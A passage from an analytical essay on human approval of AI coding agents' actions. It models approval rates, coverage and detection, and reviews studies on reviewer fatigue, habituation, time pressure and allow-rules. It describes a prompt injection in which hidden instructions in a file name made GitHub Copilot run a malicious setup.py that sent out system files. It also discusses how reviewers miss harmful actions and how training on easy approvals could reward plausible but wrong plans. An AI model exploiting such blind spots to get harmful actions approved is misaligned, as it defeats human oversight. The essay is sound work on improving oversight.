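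At L1 on this scale, AI has no role, and at L2 it only makes suggestions. At L3 it may do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. At L4 it decides and acts, but the developer can veto, and at L5 it acts with minimal human involvement. The difference between L3 and L4 is Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between approval and veto.

The median accepted level was L3 overall. Developers accepted at most L3 in 74 per cent of responses, up to a veto in 10 per cent and up to full automation in 16 per cent. Choudhuri and colleagues counted responses that fell between two levels at the lower one, which slightly favours required sign-off. By task, the median was L3 for development, testing and infrastructure, but L2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication. All the respondents worked for one company that promotes AI, which Choudhuri and colleagues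 think would, if anything, make them more willing to give up control.

These answers support a right to sign off more than they support frequent prompts. At L3, the human approves a piece of work, such as a code change or a set of tests. A developer who insists on reviewing the finished repair to the web shop may not want to approve 60 tool calls along the way. One respondent wanted to remain "a code-reviewer for my AI-generated code", a role that involves one careful decision per change.

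Developers who found a task cognitively demanding were also more likely to give up required approval (odds ratio 1.20), while those who identified strongly with a task were less likely to do so (odds ratio 0.78). Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that when demands are heavy, the burden of oversight can outweigh its value. One respondent who accepted full automation said there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing the task personally.

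## What approval counts can and cannot show about human influence

The right to refuse an agent's action helps only if harmful proposals reach the human and the human recognises them. A small model shows how these two conditions differ from the numbers in an approval log. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that reach the human as proposals, *p* the share of proposals the human sees that are harmful, *s* the share of those harmful proposals that the human detects, and *f* the share of harmless proposals that the human refuses.

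Refused harmful proposals make up a share *ps* of all prompts, and refused acceptable ones make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The human approves the rest, so

approval rate = 1 − [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Of the agent's harmful actions, a share *h* reaches the human, who refuses a share *s* of those. Therefore

share of harmful actions stopped = *hs*.

Only *s* appears in both formulas. Coverage does not affect the approval rate, because a log of prompts does not record actions that never produced a prompt.

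### Why the approval rate barely moves

Suppose that 1 per cent of prompts are harmful and that reviewers refuse 2 per cent of acceptable proposals. A careful reviewer detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones and an inattentive reviewer 13.6 per cent, which is the result of a test on paid coders in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Over 10,000 prompts, with counts rounded, they would do the following:

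| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals refused, out of 100 | 90 | 14 |
| Acceptable proposals refused, out of 9,900 | 198 | 198 |
| Harmful proposals approved | 10 | 86 |
| All proposals approved | 9,712 | 9,788 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.9% |

The inattentive reviewer lets through more than eight times as many harmful proposals, yet the two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. Even if that reviewer caught no harmful proposals, the approval rate would be only 98.0 per cent. When 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, a one-point change in the detection rate changes the approval rate by 0.01 points, while a one-point change in the false refusal rate changes it by 0.99 points. If the inattentive reviewer refused 2.8 per cent of acceptable proposals instead of 2 per cent, the two approval rates would be the same.

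Even if *p* and *f* stayed constant, an employer would need about 6,500 prompts from each reviewer to tell the careful one from the inattentive one by approval rate, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. At 60 prompts a day, that is about five months of work. A seeded test, in which someone places a wrong proposal among the real ones and blocks it from taking effect, measures *s* directly. Out of ten seeded proposals, the careful reviewer would refuse about nine and the inattentive one only one or two.

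Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that its users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this to suggest that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If 1 per cent of prompts are harmful, users who approve 97 per cent of all prompts could be refusing 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2.1 per cent of the harmless ones. They could equally be refusing only 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones and 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The company's direct test of detection is much better evidence. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but plans may also contain more that a user would want to change.

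The approval rate limits how many harmful prompts a reviewer can have caught, because the reviewer catches a harmful prompt only by refusing it. If other evidence showed that 10 per cent of prompts were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97 per cent of all prompts could have caught at most 30 per cent of the harmful ones.

An auditor can learn more by examining the proposals themselves. About 31 per cent of the careful reviewer's refusals concern harmful proposals, compared with 6 per cent of the inattentive reviewer's. An auditor who also checks a random sample of approved proposals can estimate both *p* and *s*.

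### Asking less often and stopping more

Approval frequency affects the outcome through coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer (*h*). Suppose Agent A asks about every action, so *h* = 1, and its reviewer detects and stops 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones. Agent B, whose figures are invented, asks about only 5 per cent of its actions, but these include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and its reviewer detects 60 per cent of those. The reviewer therefore stops 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the agent's harmful actions.

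If each agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, Agent A's reviewer answers 1,000 prompts and stops one or two harmful actions. Agent B's reviewer answers 50 prompts and stops about five. If approval frequency measured control, Agent A would be under far more control than Agent B.

A further formula connects frequency and coverage. Let *q* be the approval frequency and *π* the share of harmful actions among everything the agent does. Harmful prompts, as a share of all actions, equal both *hπ* and *pq*, so

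*h* = *pq* / *π*.

For Agent B, 8 of the 50 prompts are harmful, so *p* is 16 per cent and *h* is 0.16 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.8. If Agent B picked its prompts at random, *p* would be about 1 per cent and coverage about 5 per cent. Asking rarely therefore works only if the agent, or the software around it, can identify most of the harmful actions in advance. But even an approval frequency of 99 per cent doesn't guarantee any coverage, because the 1 per cent of actions that skip approval might be exactly the harmful ones. Only a frequency of 100 per cent guarantees that a human is asked about every harmful action.

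That guarantee is the best argument for asking about everything, but its value depends on how attentive the reviewer is. If Agent A's reviewer were as attentive as Agent B's, they would stop 60 per cent of harmful actions, compared with Agent B's 48 per cent. If Agent B's reviewer were as inattentive as Agent A's, they would stop only about 11 per cent. Moving from Agent B's policy to Agent A's puts a quarter more harmful actions before the reviewer, so it reduces harm unless the detection rate falls by a fifth or more, from 60 per cent to 48 or below. The dispute over frequent approval is therefore largely about how much detection falls when people review a thousand prompts instead of fifty.

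The approval rates of these two agents are also hard to compare. If the false refusal rate is 2 per cent for both, Agent A's approval rate is 97.9 per cent and Agent B's is 88.7 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the selection of prompts, since Agent B's prompts are 16 times as likely to be harmful.

### Ability and readiness to refuse

So far, *s* and *f* have been separate numbers, but the same person produces both. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to separate two traits of that person. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, so an overseer who looks for unfairness first needs a standard of fairness.

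In the theory's simplest version, each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Harmful proposals look more dangerous on average, but some look innocent and some acceptable ones look alarming. The impressions from each kind of proposal follow a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same standard deviation. The reviewer sets a threshold and refuses every proposal that looks more dangerous than that. Two formulas then recover the reviewer's traits from the refusals:

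*d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*s*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The distance between the two averages, *d′*, measures how well a reviewer can tell harmful proposals from acceptable ones, and is zero if they can't. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the averages, *c*, is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to refuse and negative if they refuse readily.

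The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people's scores on a memory test, and the same scores can describe two people reviewing proposals. The first refuses 84 per cent of harmful proposals and 16 per cent of acceptable ones, and the second refuses 98 and 50 per cent. Both have a *d′* of about 2, so they are equally able to tell harmful proposals from acceptable ones, but the second is more inclined to refuse (*c* is about −1, compared with 0 for the first). If 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, the first approves 83 per cent of all proposals and the second 50 per cent. An employer who judged ability by approval rates would wrongly conclude that the two differ greatly.

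A test that contains only harmful proposals is also misleading, because someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over some 409,000 decisions, 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About a third of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, so these rates are weak evidence of how developers perform at work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors in a test and scoring both kinds of mistake. A seeded test of approvals could likewise include harmless commands that look odd.

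Automated approvers show the same difference between ability and strictness. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several on pairs of tasks, each pairing a harmful command with a corresponding safe one, its "safe twin". One approver, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8 per cent of both the harmful and the safe commands, which gives a *d′* of zero. Another, CAPER, which receives a report of a command's effects, blocked 84.3 per cent of harmful commands and 1.0 per cent of safe ones, for a *d′* of about 3.3. Without the report, it blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe commands. The report improved CAPER's ability to tell harmful commands from safe ones, which a stricter threshold could not have done.

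In the earlier table, the careful reviewer has a *d′* of about 3.3 and the inattentive reviewer about 1.0, so the example describes a loss of ability. Suppose instead that the careful reviewer kept the same ability but grew so reluctant to refuse that the detection rate fell to 13.6 per cent. False refusals would almost disappear, and the approval rate would rise to 99.9 per cent. An approval log may therefore show growing reluctance but not a loss of ability that does just as much damage.

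Some reluctance is reasonable. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula for the best threshold, which in the terms used here is

*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed harm).

A reviewer should refuse a proposal when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from an acceptable one. If 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, and approving a harmful one is as bad as refusing an acceptable one, *β* is 99, so only very strong evidence justifies refusal. If approving a harmful one is instead 99 times as bad, *β* is 1, and the reviewer should refuse even when the evidence only slightly favours harm. The best approval rate therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

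### How much of the outcome depends on the human

Douer and Meyer also propose a direct measure of human influence. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once one knows everything the automation did. They attribute the remainder to the human and call the resulting share causal responsibility. Where the automation's only relevant output is a recommendation *Y*, and *Z* is the action that results, the measure is

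Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome *Z*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains when the recommendation *Y* is known. The ratio *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*) is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

Suppose the coding agent clears out old folders and proposes deletion for half of them and archiving for the other half. The developer gets a prompt for every folder and can switch to the other action. Before anyone sees the proposal, the outcome is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If the developer approves everything, the proposal fully determines the outcome, *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is 0, and the human share is 0 / 1 = 0. The approval frequency is 100 per cent, and the human contributes nothing. If the developer overrules one proposal in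 a thousand, at random, *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is 0.011 bits and the human share is 1.1 per cent. (If the agent always proposed deletion and the developer always agreed, both entropies would be zero and the ratio undefined.)

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of an autonomous weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every engagement. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the system is and shares its designers' preferences. The human share is below 20 per cent when the system's *d′* is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The share is this low because the operator, even with full authority, does best by following the system's recommendations. If the operator and the designers weigh the possible mistakes very differently, the human share rises, because the recommendations no longer serve the operator's aims.

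The model also gives the same human share under required approval as under a veto, provided that time plays no role.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items as intact or defective with help from an automatic classifier. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the share that people actually contributed, except when people who were poor at telling the items apart worked with an accurate classifier. These people overestimated their own ability and contributed much more than the optimal share, which was only 12 per cent in one such condition.

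Greater human influence can make decisions worse. A developer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for each folder would score 100 per cent on this measure, while a careful developer whose agent never made a mistake would never overrule it and so score zero. Yet only the careful developer meets the tracking condition, because they would have refused a bad proposal, whereas a coin toss doesn't respond to reasons. The measure is good at identifying people who merely pass on the agent's choices, but a detection rate is also needed to distinguish them from people who check and agree.

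### Where the simple model fails

Multiplying *h* by *s* gives the right answer only if *s* comes from the same harmful actions that *h* counts. This matters when a human reviews what an automatic filter has let through, because the two may miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, a classifier and human testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Humans refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15 per cent, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5 per cent. If the errors had been independent, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. A human behind that filter would therefore add much less safety than the humans' overall detection rate of 13.6 per cent implies. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes correlated errors, such as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output, as the most dangerous kind of failure. It recommends that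 evaluations measure how often human and AI together detect a hazard.

The detection rate may also depend on *p*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 50 per cent of trials, and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both hits and false alarms generally fall when targets are rare, which suggests that the threshold shifts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 per cent.

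If the same effect occurs with permission prompts, a safer agent will have a less effective reviewer. Agent B's reviewer will then benefit both from having fewer prompts and from a larger share of them being harmful. The size of the effect may be different for permission prompts, however, because reading a command differs from searching an image.

Detection can change from one task to the next. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an agent whose work contained silent defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects just after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an average detection rate can hide short periods of alertness. Repetition may lower detection further, in which case a policy of asking about everything would raise *h* but lower *s*.

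The model also leaves out harm prevented before an agent proposes an action. The share of all actions that are harmful and take effect is *π*(1 − *hs*). For Agent B this is 0.01 × 0.52, or about five actions in a thousand. Suppose another developer reviews nothing but gives an agent narrower goals and no access to customer data, so that only one action in a thousand is harmful. The share of harmful actions stopped is zero, but only one in a thousand of all actions is harmful and takes effect. Review can also lower *π* if an employee instructs an agent more cautiously because a colleague will check the result.

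In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They count as oversight the work of developers who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. *hs* does not measure severity, because it counts every harmful action equally.

People also want more from oversight than harm prevention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists fairness and the quality, reliability and accountability of decisions among the outcomes that effective oversight should improve. As a measure of human control, *hs* is least adequate on accountability. The classifier in Anthropic's test blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, so with full coverage it would far outperform the reviewers of both Agent A and Agent B with no human involved. Whether anyone can be held responsible for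 the commands it misses depends on the tracing condition, which *hs* does not measure.

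## How time pressure and repetition change an approval

A reviewer's detection rate can change from hour to hour, depending partly on how long the reviewer looks at a proposal, how soon the work is due and how many similar prompts came before. Approval latency alone doesn't show how long the reviewer looked at a proposal, because it combines waiting time and review time, which affect control in different ways.

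### Waiting and reviewing

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval at run time is the only kind of permission mechanism that pauses an agent until a human decides. The agent's surroundings can change while it waits. Suppose the coding agent asks at noon to delete a folder of temporary files, and the developer approves the request after lunch, at 12:40. If a colleague saved the only copy of last month's orders there at 12:20, the developer has approved something far more harmful than what the agent proposed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend that the software check a request again if its arguments change after the review. That would catch a different folder name, but not new contents in the same folder.

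A long wait can also result in a request being answered by default. With AutoGen's automatic replies, as under a veto, silence counts as consent from someone who may never have seen the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around a model, proposes instead that the software should never answer an open request by itself while it is running. If the user stops the agent, the software should withdraw every open request, reject any later answer and tell the model that nobody refused. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a compromise for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This limits the wait, but it protects only users who are watching or who notice the problem soon enough to undo the action.

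Review time limits what a person can read. In Yan's experiment, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. They approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task but still reported a high sense of control.

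Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds and people approved 55 per cent of the violations. With one fuller display, the median was 33.2 seconds and people approved 24 per cent of the violations. With another, the median was 38.6 seconds and they approved 33 per cent. The fuller displays also contained more evidence, so the experiment does not show that spending longer on the conventional prompt would have helped. People approved fewer violations with the quicker of the two fuller displays, although that difference may be due to chance.

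In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Taking longer may have helped them catch defects, but some of the extra time probably went into repairing them. Programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, 62 per cent compared with 43. They may have been reading or thinking in those pauses, but a keyboard log doesn't show whether they were at the computer.

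Very short reviews of automated decisions predate AI agents. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

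Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist later reported that two Cigna members had sued in a California court, arguing that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. Cigna's doctors were confirming refusals of payment, not an agent's actions, but a count would still have shown a human decision in every case, as it would for the operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on.

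### The daily load

If the coding agent needs approval for all 200 of its daily tool calls and the developer spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take 67 minutes a day. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent a little less than 20 seconds on a conventional prompt, and much longer when they had the evidence to judge a request.

| Review time per prompt | 60 prompts a day | 200 prompts a day |
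|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 8 seconds, as in Yan | 8 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 33.2 seconds, the quicker of the fuller displays in Hossain and colleagues | 33 minutes | 111 minutes |

These totals leave out the time it takes to return to interrupted work. They also assume that the developer will give each prompt as long as it needs. If the developer instead has a fixed time *B* for reviewing *n* prompts, each gets

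*t* = *B* / *n*.

When a reviewer's time is fixed, raising the approval frequency reduces the attention each approval receives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with one system that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. With 20 minutes a day, the first reviewer would have four minutes per action and the second 2.4 seconds. The paper argues that the second system has more oversight but a worse outcome, though its results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

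Deadlines further reduce how much people review. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

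Experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied more on an automated face recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by 44 per cent under high time pressure, 45 per cent under medium pressure and 31 per cent under low pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. Most participants failed to correct its errors even under low time pressure, so giving people more time may not be enough to make them catch errors.

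### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt as similar prompts recur. In the brain, it can appear as repetition suppression, a smaller response each time a stimulus is repeated. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied this effect with brain imaging in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on security warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

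A permission prompt keeps the same layout and buttons each time, but the command inside it changes. Reading a repeated message faster is sensible if the message is identical, but a developer who has learned to recognise the prompt may stop reading the command, which is the part they need to check.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Self-reports may understate the problem. In Anthropic's test, the detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Attention declines more for some requests than for others. Among the practitioners, 77 per cent said they looked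 more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests.

Some decline in attention is also reasonable. Someone who has seen 200 harmless prompts has evidence that the next one will probably be harmless too. That justifies spending less time on routine commands, but not skipping the review of a command whose failure would do serious damage.

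Automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, can affect even the first approval prompt, because it comes from trust in the system and not from repetition. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The experimenters simulated the AI, so the results show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any real product performs.

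*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides such mistakes into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A developer makes the first kind of error by allowing a harmful deletion because the agent proposed it. They make the second kind by not checking the 140 tool calls that produced no prompt, because they assume the agent would have asked about anything dangerous.

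### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers over seven months of 2025, using public records of pull requests submitted by AI coding agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that people can review before it is accepted. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

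Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the least experienced tenth to 42.4 per cent in the most experienced, with some dips in between, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Most other reviews contained comments without a verdict, so a review that did not approve was often not a refusal. Overall approval also rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, with 52 per cent of reviewers approving a larger share and 28 per cent a smaller one.

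Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. The average fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. People whose approval rates rose more tended to reduce their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). Yet the median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of humans'. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below approval of agents' code. The comparison is limited to reviewers as a group, because only 26 reviewers of agents' code had enough data in both periods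 to measure individual changes. It is also limited by the small number of reviews of human code that remained by July.

Later pull requests were not smaller, so size does not explain the rise in approval. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, though the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations of the rise.

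| Reading | Why approval would rise | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Reviewers learn that agents' code is usually good | Approval rose only for agents' code, and all four main agents received updates in 2025 | Reviewers would be expected to keep inspecting as closely, but comments fell |
| Workload | Reviewers with a growing backlog end up approving | Latency rose about 3.5 times | Latency and approval were barely correlated |
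| Habituation | Reviewers inspect less after many uneventful reviews | Approval rose and comments fell in the same people | Better code also leaves less to comment on |

Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. Their main reason is the fall in comments, but this is weak evidence because people comment mostly when they find something to discuss. The most important gap in the data, as they acknowledge, is that it includes no direct measure of code quality over time.

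Approval can rise because the code improves or because reviewers miss more faults. Suppose that every review without approval is a refusal, and that reviewers refuse 90 per cent of faulty pull requests and 5 per cent of sound ones. If the share of faulty pull requests fell from 79 to 62 per cent and reviewers stayed equally careful, approval would rise from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent. It would rise by the same amount if the code did not improve but reviewers refused only 72 per cent of faulty pull requests, missing almost three times as many as before.

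Latency doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed a request either, because it includes the time the request spent waiting. If active review fell from ten minutes to five while waiting rose from 224 minutes to 805, total latency would still rise from 3.9 hours to 13.5. An employer who took longer latency as a sign of greater care would conclude that review had become more careful, when reviewers had spent half as long on it. Software can separate the two periods by recording when a reviewer opens a request, although the request may stay open while the reviewer does something else.

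### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage goes beyond lapses of attention. They argue that a user who wants the agent to finish a job must also judge its steps, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

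Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favor plans that are easy to approve over correct ones, which would make later oversight even harder.

The argument about skills rests partly on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and less on studies of people who have overseen agents for months or years. But the link between programming skill and catching defects has direct support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If relying on agents erodes programming skill, reviewers will probably catch fewer defects.

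Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The programming experiment gives the objection some support. Participants resolved 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. If feedback was the cause, adaptation depends on people finding out what they missed, which they seldom do after clicking "allow" on a prompt.

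Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations, reasoning traces and logs necessary but, unlike others, don't expect them to solve the problem. They point out that users rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong one. They also want employers to enforce breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, because better tools can't give a reviewer a break or assign someone with the right expertise.

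A more radical objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want. One reply is that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now. Another is that training on human preferences may not fix the problem if the people giving the feedback have become less critical.

They also propose monitoring whether review time falls while approval rates stay constant, or fails to grow as an agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that the measure may lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows the employer is timing each review can leave the prompt open for 20 seconds without reading it.

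### Allow-rules and skipped checks

Many users reduce the load by preventing prompts from appearing. They can write an allow-rule, a standing instruction to run matching commands without asking, or click "don't ask again" on a prompt. They can also start a session in a mode that skips the checks altogether. Anthropic reported how common this was among users of Claude Code in mid-2026:

- As of June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands.
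- Five per cent allowed every Bash command. Another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere.
- Some 62 per cent had used the mode that skips checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for Bash.
- A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The company published these figures to explain why it was making an automatic check the default instead of prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The 62 per cent also includes people who may have skipped a check only once. Allow-rules don't always reduce control, either. A developer who lets the agent run the project's tests without asking has made one considered decision instead of many hurried ones. A rule that allows any Python script is harder to defend, because the developer can't know in advance what those scripts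 will do.

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users accept this risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper analyses. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests that harmless requests push people towards more permissive settings, but presents this as a belief based on a single observation. However, 22 per cent of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

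Users can turn approval checks off, so an agent's default settings are a poor guide to how often people approve its actions. Suppose all sessions are equally long. If one agent asks for approval of 30 per cent of its actions by default, and users turn the checks off in a quarter of sessions, its actual approval frequency is 22.5 per cent. If a stricter agent asks about every action, but users turn the checks off in 80 per cent of sessions, its actual approval frequency is 20 per cent. An assessor who read only the default settings would still rate the stricter agent as less autonomous.

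## What the approver can see of the agent's action

A rested reviewer with plenty of time will still approve a harmful command if nothing in the approval prompt distinguishes it from a harmless one. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows more than another. With AI agents, this can occur within a single request.

### From the agent's plan to the command's effect

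Suppose the coding agent is installing a payment library for the web shop and asks to run the command "python3 setup.py".

1. Before asking, the agent has read the library's instructions, some of the shop's files and an error message from an earlier attempt, and has planned its next steps. The prompt contains little or none of this.
2. The prompt shows the command, perhaps with a short description by the agent.
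3. The developer can infer that Python will run a file called setup.py, a common name for installation scripts, and that the request fits the task. They can't infer what the file contains.
4. If the developer clicks "allow", the script runs with the developer's own access rights. It might only install the library, or it might also delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives this command as an example of a short approval prompt that reveals almost nothing. It comes from a report about GitHub Copilot in which hidden instructions in a file name led the agent to run a malicious setup.py that sent system files to an attacker's server. This was a prompt injection attack, which plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

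If a harmless script and a malicious one produce the same prompt, a developer who relies on the prompt alone will refuse both equally often. The detection rate then equals the false refusal rate and *d′* is zero, however carefully the developer reads the prompt. A longer review helps only if the developer opens the script, which may call other scripts or a compiled program that few people could read.

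Some approval prompts don't show the whole command. One user reported that Codex displayed only the part before the symbol "&&", which hid any commands chained after it. Other prompts are complete but hard to read. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script with error handling and checks.

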